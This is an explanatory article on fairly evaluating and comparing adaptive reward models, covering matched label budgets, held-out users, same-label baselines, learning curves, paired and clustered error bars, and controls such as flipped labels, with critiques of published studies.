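RewardBench 2 has no training set, but it is large enough for this experiment, with 1,763 prompts excluding Ties. An evaluator can divide these into five parts, keeping related prompts together, then fine-tune a copy of each model on four parts and score it on the fifth. Repeating this with a fresh copy for each part ensures that every prompt is used to test a copy that did not train on it. Each copy has a label budget of about 1,410 prompts, more than Zhang and colleagues' minimum of 1,000. The evaluator must choose all settings using only the four training parts.

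About twenty models would give 190 pairs to rank. They should include trained reward models, general-purpose judges and a few closed models, and each should go through as many of these conditions as possible:

| Preparation | Models | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a good prompt and several ratings per answer | all | performance as released |
| The same 32 examples in the prompt | all that accept prompts | performance with a small label budget, including closed models |
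| Fine-tuning on the same 32 examples | open | whether a small budget changes the ranking |
| Fine-tuning on about 1,410 prompts | open | performance after substantial equal training |
| Fine-tuning on as many items from another source | open | whether the benchmark's own labels are necessary |

The 32 examples must come from the training parts in every round. The untrained models need several ratings per answer, so that avoidable ties don't inflate the measured benefit of fine-tuning.

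The evaluator could then repeat the experiment on a second benchmark, such as Preference Proxy Evaluations, and check whether the two benchmarks rank the models more similarly after training. Closer agreement alone would not show that the rankings had become more accurate, because models can learn similar shortcuts from both benchmarks. A stronger test is to have all the original and fine-tuned models pick the best of several answers to new prompts from another source, and to check the chosen answers independently.

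If the ranking after training predicts how well the fine-tuned models choose answers, people who plan to adapt a reward model can rely on it. If the direct ranking predicts this equally well, the extra training has added work without improving the comparison. If the fine-tuned models choose worse answers than the originals despite higher benchmark scores, training on the labels has mostly fitted them to RewardBench 2.

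## Testing reward models that are built to adapt

Train-before-test works when a benchmark has one standard for a good answer. But some reward models have to follow many standards, such as a new user's taste or a criterion a company has just written. A reward model can't follow a new standard without information about it, and labelled examples are the most direct kind, so a few labels from the test distribution are part of the task.

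Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, show how much a model can lose without them. Let q be the probability that a particular user prefers the first of two answers. A model that cannot tell users apart has to pick one answer for everybody, while an adaptive model can pick for each user. Their best possible success rates are

$$\underbrace{\max(\mathbb{E}[q],\,1-\mathbb{E}[q])}_{\text{one choice for everybody}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\max(q,\,1-q)]}_{\text{one choice per user}}$$

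where the averages run over users. If 51% of users always prefer the first answer and 49% always prefer the second, the left side is 51% and the right side is 100%. Better judgement about quality cannot raise the 51%. If all users agree, the two sides are equal and personal labels have nothing to add.

### Episodes and held-out users

Meta-learning researchers test adaptation on tasks that the method has not trained on. For reward models, a task can be a user, a language or a criterion. With users, the procedure is as follows:

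1. The evaluator divides the users into training, validation and test users.
2. The developer trains the shared part of the model on the training users' labels and chooses all settings on the validation users.
3. For each test user, the method gets a few labelled pairs and then predicts that user's choices on other pairs, the queries. This is one episode.
4. The method discards what it learned about that user before the next episode, and the evaluator averages the scores over all test users.

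The label budget is the number of labelled pairs per test user. A report should also give the number of training users. Barreto and colleagues derive an error bound with a term that shrinks only with more raters, not with more labels from each, and in their experiments accuracy rose with the number of raters. A method trained on 100 raters may therefore beat one trained on 20, even if both get ten labels from each test user.

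Holding out pairs while keeping the same users makes the test much easier. Variational Preference Learning (VPL), an earlier method that turns a user's labelled pairs into a user vector, was tested this way. Its four simulated raters each cared about one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and all four also supplied training data. At test time the method received two to eight labelled pairs and only had to identify which of the four known raters had labelled them. Barreto and colleagues' own method got about the same accuracy on this test (61.6% against 61.5%), but they point out that the test doesn't measure accuracy on new users. The same problem arises with criteria, since a model trained on "prefer the shorter answer" only needs to recognise that rule when it appears again in the test.

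Pairs from one user can also overlap. If a user ranked answers A, B and C to the same prompt, and the labelled pairs include A over B and B over C, the model can infer the answer to the query "A or C?" from those two labels. The evaluator should therefore keep all comparisons from one conversation on the same side of the split.

### Reward features and the zero-shot baseline

Barreto and colleagues built a reward model that computes a list of numbers φ(x, y), the reward features, for each answer. It then weights them with a vector w that belongs to user h:

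$$r_h(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, w_h \rangle = \sum_i \phi_i(x,y)\, w_{h,i}$$

During training, the model learns the features and the training raters' vectors together. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only w, by logistic regression on the user's labelled pairs. With 32 features, that means fitting 32 numbers.

The main test used synthetic users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The adaptive model trained on preferences from 60 users and then adapted to 500 new ones. The baseline was an ordinary reward model trained on the same kind of data, but without information about which user gave each label. It scored 62.6% on the new users without any labels from them.

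| Labels per new user | Reward-feature model | Unadapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 62.6 |
| 5 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| 10 | 70.5 | 62.6 |
| 30 | 76.6 | 62.6 |
| 90 | 79.0 | 62.6 |

The table shows why a zero-shot baseline is useful. With five labels or fewer, the adapted model does worse than a model with no information about the user. For a service, personal weights are therefore worth using only after a user has labelled somewhere between five and ten pairs. Starting each new user at the training raters' average weights might avoid the early loss. The baseline should get no labels, because comparing against its unadapted score shows how much adaptation helps.

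But the baseline can't show which adaptive method is better, since any sensible use of ten labels might beat 62.6%. Barreto and colleagues therefore gave the same ten labels to several other methods. One was a linear head, a new last layer fitted to each user on top of the ordinary reward model's frozen features. It scored 62.85%, so the gain of 7.95 points splits as

$$70.53 - 62.58 = (70.53 - 62.85) + (62.85 - 62.58) = 7.68 + 0.27$$

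On these figures, nearly all of the gain comes from keeping raters separate while learning the features. The comparison is fair in its use of labels, but the linear head may have been weaker than necessary. It had to fit 1,024 parameters per user, compared with 32 for the reward-feature model, and used the same learning rate. It might have performed better with ten labels if it had been tuned separately and regularised more strongly.

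The comparison with prompted language models is less convincing. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o saw the same ten labelled pairs in their prompts and scored about 50%. However, the prompt told them to act as an "impartial judge" of quality and be as objective as possible, and such a judge would have no reason to favour adverbs. It presented the ten pairs as help with understanding the task, without mentioning that they came from the person whose next choice the model had to predict. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the examples and applied their own standards. That seems right, but a prompt that asked them to imitate this user might have changed that.

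These users were all simulated. A further test used existing reward models as the users, and the method adapted to a held-out reward model with 50 labels. It matched or beat both the unadapted model and the linear head in most cases. The test left out pairs on which fewer than three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the gains apply to contested pairs and would be smaller on ordinary ones.

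### Do binary choices identify a reward?

A transformer can also adapt without fitting any weights, by reading a new person's choices as context and predicting the next one. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study this mathematically. Let d be the difference between two answers' features, and let z be +1 or −1 depending on which answer the person chose. After M choices, their one-layer model predicts the choice on a new pair with feature difference d_q as

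$$P(z_q = 1) = \sigma\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j\Big)^{\!\top} U\, d_q\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and U is a matrix fixed in training. If θ is the person's true weight vector, the average in the inner brackets approaches

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(\tfrac12 d^\top\theta)\, d\big]$$

as M grows. This is a curved function of θ, and no single matrix can straighten it for every possible person. For some people, the predicted probabilities therefore stay wrong however many choices the model reads.

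The proof by Sun and colleagues covers only this one-layer model, so it does not support their broader conclusion that adapting to unseen people from binary choices alone is impossible even for expressive transformers. Under the Bradley-Terry model they assume, how often a person picks the better answer indicates how strongly they prefer it. Ordinary logistic regression on enough of the person's choices would therefore recover θ, as long as the features are known and vary in every direction. The choices identify the reward in this setting, but the one-layer model fails to extract it. A model can also get the probabilities wrong and still rank the better answer first, so accuracy can suffer less than the theorem suggests.

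Their remedy is response time. People decide faster when they have a strong preference, and in a standard model of decision-making the average choice divided by the average time t gives the strength directly:

$$d^\top\theta = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid d]}{\mathbb{E}[t \mid d]}$$

In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, adding response times lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 90.5% for new people who resembled the training population but raised it from 69.4% to 87.5% for those who did not. On data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, adding response times raised accuracy for an unfamiliar group from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 example choices.

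Both versions had the same number of choices, but one also had timing data, which measured how strong each preference was. The comparison shows that timing is useful, but it doesn't establish that a transformer is a good way to adapt, because the experiments lack both a logistic regression on the same 16 choices and a baseline that uses no choices. The no-choice baseline would be easy to add because the participants had rated every food beforehand and the model's features came from those ratings. Picking the option with the higher average rating would already be personalized to each participant.

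### New tasks and new languages

A company adapting a reward model to a task can often afford thousands of labels. In *GRAM* (2025), Wang, Gan and colleagues first train a language model to write two answers to each prompt, which requires no preference labels. They then train it to choose between two answers on 400,000 general preference pairs, and finally fine-tune it on 1,000 to 10,000 pairs about either summaries or harmlessness. With 3,000 summary pairs, GRAM scores 75.6%, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on all 92,000 summary pairs.

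The baselines here did get the same labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned general reward models on the same numbers of task pairs, as well as a plain model that had no other preference training, and GRAM came out ahead of them. A smaller experiment shows where some of the advantage comes from. All four models had 5,000 labelled summary pairs:

| Unlabelled training before the 5,000 labels | Accuracy |
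|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| 100,000 general answer pairs, summaries removed | 67.4 |
| 100,000 general answer pairs, summaries included | 71.6 |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7 |

Training on unrelated answers adds 10.9 points, and using unlabelled summaries instead adds another 7.3. Two methods with equal label budgets can therefore differ by several points because one has seen more unlabelled text from the target task. Summarization also may not have been a "new" task for GRAM, since its general data included summaries. GRAM could have had experience with the task even at the start of its curve, where it had seen zero task pairs. Two tasks also provide only two episodes, too few to predict how GRAM would do on a third.

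The same unequal comparison appears in specialised fields. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) trained a reward model on 3,000 preference pairs from medical consultations. They report that it scored 83.0% on a medical test, ahead of GPT-4o at 81.0% and Claude 3 Sonnet at 80.0%, both used as released. A Bradley-Terry model trained on 3,000 pairs scored 68.0%. The result is therefore good evidence that GFRIEND uses labels better than ordinary training does, but poor evidence that it judges medical answers better than GPT-4o would with the same examples. The two-point lead over GPT-4o is also a difference of ten pairs in a test set of 500.

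For languages with little preference data, examples can come from a related language. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on safety, helpfulness and question-answering data translated into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. Its method trains a retriever, a model that searches a collection for useful examples, to find labelled examples in better-resourced Indian languages such as Hindi. The method puts these examples in front of each answer before the reward model scores it. On the safety data, an 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 52.1% with no examples, 57.8% with eight examples from an older trained retriever called EPR, and 68.1% with Relic.

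The zero-shot reward model had no labels, so the 16-point gain over it mixes labels and method. EPR is the more useful baseline, but it searched only the target language, while Relic also had the example collections in other languages. Ghosal and colleagues ran EPR's training objective with those collections too, and it reached 64.12%:

$$68.09 - 57.82 = (68.09 - 64.12) + (64.12 - 57.82) = 3.97 + 6.30$$

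More than half of Relic's lead over EPR therefore comes from the extra data. The label budget is also well over eight labels, because the retriever trains on labelled examples in the target language. The experiment holds out items rather than languages, so it measures performance in four known languages and does not test how Relic would do in a fifth without retraining.

Two checks would make the result easier to interpret. The first, as with RewardBench's translated coding problems, is to confirm that no Bodo test item has its labelled Hindi version in the example collection. The second is to test whether the retriever does some of the judging through its choice of examples. It could, because it is trained to find examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower the scores of bad ones, and at test time it searches separately for each of the two answers. Giving both answers the same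 examples would rule this out. Training a simple classifier on the retriever's text features with the same labels would measure how much of the judging the retriever can do alone.

### Benchmarks for personal preferences

PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, is the benchmark closest to the episode protocol. It draws on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. Every user has at least five labelled pairs. The planned split was 40% of users for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing, but the published counts for Chatbot Arena are 23, 19 and 89. A method may learn from a test user's context pairs, often 5 to 15 of them, and must predict the user's choices on the remaining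 pairs.

| Benchmark | Test users | Information about each test user |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena | 89 | labelled pairs (median of 7 per user, queries included) |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM | 378 | labelled pairs (median of 22 per user, queries included) |
| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 | ten past questions with background, no preference labels |

Ryan and colleagues include several baselines: a judge with no user information, judges given demographic details or notes from earlier conversations, and three earlier adaptive methods, among them VPL. They also train an ordinary reward model on everything except the test users' queries, so its training data includes those users' context labels, mixed in with everyone else's. This model is a strong control because it has learned the benchmark's general preferences and lacks only information about which user gave each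 label.

SynthesizeMe has a language model guess the reasons behind a user's choices, write a short description of the user and pick the most informative past choices to show the judge. On Chatbot Arena, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, this raises accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%. Showing the selected choices without the description also gives 62.0%, and on PRISM it does slightly better than the full method (57.8% against 57.0%). For this judge, the user's past choices in the prompt account for the whole gain. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, seems to benefit from the description, but the Chatbot Arena scores have a margin of error of about four points either way.

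The zero-shot scores are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language model judges disagreed strongly, which pushes an unadapted judge's accuracy towards 50%. The benchmark is good for comparing adaptive methods, but its gains overstate how much personal labels would improve accuracy on an ordinary mix of questions.

Published scores may not all cover the same users. *P-GenRM* (2026), a later method, reports a Chatbot Arena evaluation set of 131 users, which is the whole collection rather than only the 89 test users. Comparing its scores with those of SynthesizeMe therefore requires first checking which users each paper tested.

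*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name but very different rules. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and accompanied by a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers the list and one that avoids it. The benchmark has no training users of its own and no labelled pairs from the test users. The default protocol also leaves out the user's past questions, because including them in the prompt made reward models less accurate.

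Its headline result, a best score of 75.94% in any domain, therefore comes from a model that was given no information about the users. Ma and colleagues attribute above-chance scores to an overlap between personal wishes and general preferences. Differences in answer quality may also contribute. Their human raters scored the rejected answers 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on a five-point scale for correctness, relevance and helpfulness, so a model that judges general quality can often pick the right answer. The five personalised reward models in the comparison mostly scored lower than the general ones, but they had been trained on Chatbot Arena users and were given no labelled pairs to adapt to here. The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether a model can use a profile, but it cannot test few-shot adaptation to preferences.

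*PersonaFeedback* (2025) also tests the use of background information, and compares models that retrieve a user's stored memories with a "No Persona" condition. This baseline makes it possible to measure how much the personal information helps, as an unadapted model does in a few-shot test.

### Baselines that use the same labels

Comparing a new adaptive method with four baselines that take little compute would settle most arguments about it. Each baseline gets the same labelled pairs from the same test users as the new method, and has its settings chosen on the validation users.

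- **Labels in the prompt.** A language model judge sees the user's labelled pairs, with an instruction to predict this person's next choice.
- **Linear head.** The evaluator fits a new last layer to the user's pairs, on top of an ordinary reward model's frozen features.
- **Nearest neighbour.** For each query, the evaluator finds the most similar labelled pair and copies its verdict. If this does as well as the new method, the queries may simply be too close to the examples.
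- **Wrong user.** The new method adapts to a different test user's labels and then predicts the original user's choices.

The wrong-user control keeps the number of labels, the format and the kind of question the same, and changes only whose labels the method receives. If accuracy hardly drops, the method mostly learned about the benchmark or about tastes that nearly everyone shares. If accuracy falls below the unadapted score, the method has learned something specific to one person that makes its predictions worse for another. The evaluator should draw the other user at random several times, since a single pair of users may happen to agree. On a benchmark with profiles instead of labels, the evaluator can swap the profiles.

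### One episode with numbers

Suppose a reward model has two features, detail and warmth, and a new user labels ten pairs. In five of them, one answer is one unit more detailed and equally warm, and the user picks the more detailed answer four times. In the other five, one answer is one unit warmer and equally detailed, and the user picks the warmer answer once. Logistic regression without regularisation then gives

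$$w_{\text{detail}} = \ln\frac{4}{1} = 1.39 \qquad w_{\text{warmth}} = \ln\frac{1}{4} = -1.39$$

In the first query, answer A is one unit more detailed than B and half a unit warmer. The gap in reward is 1.39 × 1 − 1.39 × 0.5 = 0.69, so the model predicts that the user prefers A, with a probability of 67%. The evaluator checks this prediction against the user's real choice and goes on to the next query with the same weights. The model handles each query separately, so the episode is not transductive. If the model gets 37 of the 50 queries right, its score for this user is 74%.

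The evaluator then runs the baselines on the same 50 queries and repeats everything for, say, 100 test users. The results below are invented:

| Method | Labels from the user being tested | Right out of 50, first user | Mean accuracy, 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0 | 31 | 63 |
| Nearest neighbour | 10 | 30 | 64 |
| Labels in the prompt | 10 | 33 | 66 |
| Linear head | 10 | 35 | 67 |
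| New method, wrong user | 0 (10 from someone else) | 32 | 65 |
| New method | 10 | 37 | 70 |

Adapting with the new method raises the score by seven points on average. The gain is still two points when the labels come from the wrong person, so about five points depend on having the right user's labels. The method scores three points higher than the best baseline given the same labels, and this difference is the gain attributable to the method itself.

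Every user in this example has 50 queries. Real users have different numbers of queries, so the overall score depends on how it is averaged. If one user has 200 queries and a score of 80%, and another has 50 queries and a score of 60%, pooling the queries gives 76%, while averaging the two users' scores gives 70%. The average over users better summarizes how well a method serves a new person, because it gives the most active users no extra weight.

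## Measuring and reporting the difference

A comparison at one label budget can favour whichever method suits that budget. Plotting each method's accuracy at, say, 0, 8, 32 and 128 labels is more informative. All scores must come from the same test items, so the evaluator has to set aside enough adaptation examples for the largest budget before scoring anything. Each larger set of examples should contain the smaller ones, since otherwise a change in accuracy could come from using different examples rather than more of them.

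### Curves that cross

Suppose an invented study adapts one open judge in two ways, by putting the examples in its prompt and by a new method:

| Labels | Examples in the prompt | New method | New method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 75.0 | 73.0 | −2.0 |
| 32 | 76.5 | 77.0 | +0.5 |
| 128 | 77.0 | 80.0 | +3.0 |

The prompt does better with eight labels and the new method does better with 128, so testing only one of these label counts would determine which method a paper recommended. The curves cross at about 24 labels if the points are joined by straight lines on a logarithmic axis.

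Real curves often cross too. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites a comparison of learning algorithms in which the curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five language models sort 200 news articles into four topics. They measured F1, a score that penalises both missed and false labels. With no examples, Llama 3.3 70B led the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 90.7 to 52.5. With two examples it trailed 63.5 to 86.6, and with eight it led again, 78.1 to 55.3. They used one fixed set of examples at each budget, so an unlucky set could explain some of these swings. They also corrected a scoring program that misread many of the 70B model's longer replies. An evaluator should therefore report the share of unreadable replies at every budget.

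Crossing curves also make it risky to drop methods early. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) tested a procedure that discards the weakest learners as the training set grows. The procedure nearly always kept the best or second-best learner when the curves rarely crossed, but did much worse when they crossed often.

### Errors from the test items

A different set of test items would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If two methods have accuracies p_A and p_B on n items, the standard error of the difference, ignoring that both methods saw the same items, is

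$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

For the Activation RM results on *RewardBench*, n = 2,465.

| Comparison on Qwen | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation RM with 130 examples, against the zero-shot judge | 5.27 | 1.24 | 2.8 to 7.7 |
| Activation RM with 130 examples, against 12 examples | 1.18 | 1.20 | −1.2 to 3.5 |

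The gain over the zero-shot judge is clear, but the gain from the extra 118 examples is uncertain. Those examples may still help, since the interval also includes a gain of three points. To claim that two methods are equally good, an evaluator needs to fix a margin in advance, such as one point, and show that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests.

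A paired analysis is usually more sensitive, because two methods tend to find the same items hard. It needs the result for every item. Here are invented counts for the study above, with 128 labels and 2,000 test items:

| | Prompt right | Prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New method right | 1,410 | 190 |
| New method wrong | 130 | 270 |

Only the 320 items on which exactly one method is right say anything about which is better. Let b = 190 be the number that only the new method gets right and c = 130 the number that only the prompt gets right. Then

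$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n} = 3.0 \text{ points} \qquad SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.89 \text{ points}$$

compared with 1.30 points for the unpaired error. McNemar's exact test uses the same counts. If the methods were equally good, each of the 320 items would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 190 to 130 would occur about once in a thousand tries. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini this way. One of its intervals reaches 25 points in either direction, which is a useful warning about small tests.

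Chai and colleagues' paper has no item-by-item results, but its totals limit the possible outcomes of a paired test. If the Activation RM and the zero-shot judge had no mistakes in common, the paired standard error would reach its maximum of 1.43 points, and the 5.27-point gain would still be 3.7 times that. The 1.18-point gain between the versions with 12 and 130 examples is a net difference of 29 pairs. It would be significant only if the two versions differed in correctness on fewer than about 200 pairs, or 8% of the test, which is possible for two versions of one model.

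When item-level results are missing, the ordinary standard error of one model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of a difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are usually close. For the Activation RM, the estimate is about 0.85 points, so the 1.18-point gain would be 1.4 standard errors. Wang tested this rule only on questions with correct answers, not on preference benchmarks. The paper also separates the error due to the choice of questions from the error due to random variation in a model's answers. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the second, which is often the larger. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, averaging cut the typical paired error from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

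These formulas assume the items are independent. RewardBench's code pairs are not, because each problem appears in six programming languages. Miller found a similar problem with MGSM, which repeats mathematics questions in several languages. Treating each question and its translations as one cluster raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For groups of m items whose results have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If Chai and colleagues' test included all 984 code pairs and the six versions of a problem always had the same result, the unpaired standard error would rise from 1.24 to about 2.1 points. The 5.27-point gain would still be significant, but most of the smaller leads in their tables would be even less certain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in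 typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Errors from the choice of adaptation examples

A method that gets eight lucky examples may beat a better method that gets eight poor ones. Adding test items cannot fix this, because one set of examples affects the verdicts on all of them. The evaluator has to repeat the adaptation with several random sets, or draws. If the difference between two methods has a variance of σ²_items from item to item and σ²_draws from draw to draw, then with n items and R draws

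$$SE^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{draws}}}{R}$$

In the invented study, suppose the new method's three-point lead varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1.5 points:

| Test items | Draws | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.7 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 to 6.0 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |

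With one draw of few-shot examples, McNemar's test can show that the new method is better with those examples, but the method may not be better with another set. Using ten draws helps more than using ten times as many test items. However, it would be wrong to treat ten draws on 2,000 items as 20,000 independent results. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) makes the same point about repeated training runs, where pooling all the results makes the variation between runs almost vanish from the calculated error.

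A bootstrap can handle both sources of error. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed one for models trained from different random starting points. It can be extended to adaptation examples:

1. Draw ten sets of adaptation examples and give the same ten sets to both methods.
2. Score both methods on every test item after each draw, and record which verdicts are right.
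3. Pick ten draws at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Pick test items in the same way, keeping all versions of a problem together.
4. Calculate the average difference between the methods on this resampled data, using the same draws and items for both.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

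Ignoring variation from either training runs or test examples can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, an older language model, with 25 training runs for each. Resampling only the runs gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the test examples gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132.

The draws also need to be reasonably independent. Two random sets of 80 examples from a pool of 130 share about 49 of them, so their results will vary less than results from independent sets would. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, measured a related effect in few-shot image classification. On a dataset of 840 texture images, one method's accuracy had a margin of error of 0.52 points when 600 tasks reused the same images. When each image could appear only once, which allowed about eight tasks, the margin was 4.50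 points. The narrower margin applies to new tasks made from the same images, but most readers want to know how the method would perform on new images.

Chai and colleagues report one score for each number of examples, with no error estimate for the choice of examples. The 5.27-point gain would lose its significance only if that choice gave the score a standard deviation of more than about 2.4 points. This seems unlikely because their five scores with 12 to 130 examples lie within 1.3 points of one another, although the example sets may overlap.

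Testing several methods at several budgets also makes false positives more likely. Comparing every pair of six methods takes 15 tests, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to any number of models and recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. A simpler precaution is to name one main comparison, including its label budget, before running the test.

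### Checking a printed percentage

Readers can sometimes spot an error in a printed percentage P without item-level data, because the number of correct items must be whole. They can multiply P by the number of items n, divide by 100 and round to the nearest whole number k. If 100k/n does not round to P, there is an error.

- The zero-shot judge's 71.97% of 2,465 is 1,774.06 pairs. Since 1,774 / 2,465 is 71.97%, the figure fits.
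- LoRA's 73.56% is 1,813.25 pairs. But 1,813 correct pairs would give 73.55% and 1,814 would give 73.59%, so the figure does not fit.

A single fit is weak evidence. With two decimals, about n in 10,000 arbitrary percentages will fit a set of n items by chance. That is 25% for 2,465 items but only 2% for the 228 Chat items, so section scores are more informative than the overall score. All four of the zero-shot judge's section scores fit, which would happen by chance about six times in a million.

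A score can fit poorly without being wrong, because the paper may have averaged several runs, given half a point for ties, left out unreadable replies or weighted some items more heavily. A reader can test for averaging by replacing n with n times the number of runs. LoRA's 92.41% on Chat could be an average of ten full runs, but not of two to six.

### Controls that show what the labels taught

An adapted method can beat an unadapted one for several reasons, and a few extra runs can separate them:

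| Control | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The same examples with half of their labels flipped | how much of the gain comes from format and needs no correct labels |
| A one-feature rule, such as "choose the shorter answer", fitted to the same labels | how far a shortcut alone can go |
| The same number of examples from another benchmark | how much comes from general familiarity with judging |
| A second benchmark that played no part in adaptation | whether the gain transfers |

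Flipping exactly half of the labels is safer than shuffling them. In a set of eight random labels, six or more will be correct about 14% of the time, and the control would then still contain useful information.

The best-known use of this control comes from text classification. As Dwivedi and Soni recount, Min and colleagues found that random labels in a prompt's examples did little harm on several tasks, which suggests that the examples mainly conveyed the format and the kind of input. Later experiments, however, found that the effect of wrong labels varies between tasks and that large models can learn to follow labels that contradict their usual answers. Evaluators therefore have to run the control on each new method.

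The flipped-label control is harder to interpret when a judge starts far below chance. On PreferenceHack's length split, Qwen's accuracy rose from 1.41% to 78.37%. Flipped labels might raise it to 50% by making its verdicts erratic, so only the 28 points above 50% clearly require correct labels.

Length, expressed uncertainty and the position of the answer are good candidates for the one-feature rule. *One Bias After Another* reduced reward models' biases on all three by removing a single direction from their internal representations. Other failures were more complex, so a method that easily beats every one-feature rule may still have learned a complicated shortcut.

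Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, compared 12 language models on 16 classification datasets against a rule that always gives the most common label. The models rarely beat this rule by a statistically significant margin on datasets released after their training data was collected, but they did so much more often on older datasets. Those models are long out of date, and newer datasets can differ in other ways, but the fixed rule and the comparison by release date are still useful controls. On preference pairs in random order, always choosing the first answer gets only 50%, so a rule based on length is a harder baseline to beat.

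The evaluation also needs testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls with a known effect. For an adapted reward model, the evaluator could compare two runs of the same method, then compare the method with a deliberately weakened copy. The error bars are too small if the analysis finds a difference between the two runs much more than 5% of the time. If it fails to detect the difference from the weakened copy, the evaluation needs a larger sample.

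### When the competing model is closed

When a closed model gets the same examples in its prompt, the evaluator should report the exact model version, the date and the prompt, because the provider may later change or withdraw the model. If the model gets no examples, its score belongs in a separate table of zero-shot results, and the evaluator should not claim that the adapted method surpasses it.

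When only a published score is available, Sellam and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the new method and showing where the published score falls relative to it. This treats the published score as exact, so the comparison deserves extra caution. Both scores must also come from the same test items.

### Testing on new items

Controls on an old benchmark cannot rule out every shortcut, and new items are a stronger check. Labelling them is expensive, so Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, label only items on which reward models strongly disagree. They rescale each model's scores s to run from 0 to 1. For models A and B, they then look for the prompt and answers y₁ and y₂ with the largest

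$$\big|[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)]-[s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)]\big|$$

They rewrote prompts from six existing benchmarks and collected answers from a pool of 20 language models. They then selected ten items for each of the 45 pairs among ten reward models, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better answer in each of the 450 items.

The ranking differed considerably from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranks much higher there, came last and agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its items. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the adjudicator, so the average agreement is close to 50% however good the models are (the ten published rates average 49.9%). The 24.9% rate therefore doesn't mean that the Skywork model would be wrong three times out of four in ordinary use.

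The rescaling may also affect the ranking. If a reward model gives one answer an extreme score, rescaling shrinks the gaps between its other scores. The selected items will then mostly be those on which the scores of the model it is compared with are furthest apart, and that model is probably more accurate on those items.

Using a model as adjudicator is inexpensive but risky. On 200 items, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, and two other language models agreed nearly as often. This is good evidence that the verdicts are reasonable, but it comes from three people in one field. Claude's instructions also asked it to weigh depth against conciseness, and in one published example it preferred a more comprehensive answer to a shorter one. Reward models that prefer short answers may therefore lose partly because Claude judges by a different standard.

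Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 items selected in this way and reported that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9. The six domain scores average 56.8 before fine-tuning and 58.0 after, so the gain appears to be 1.2 points instead of 3.1.

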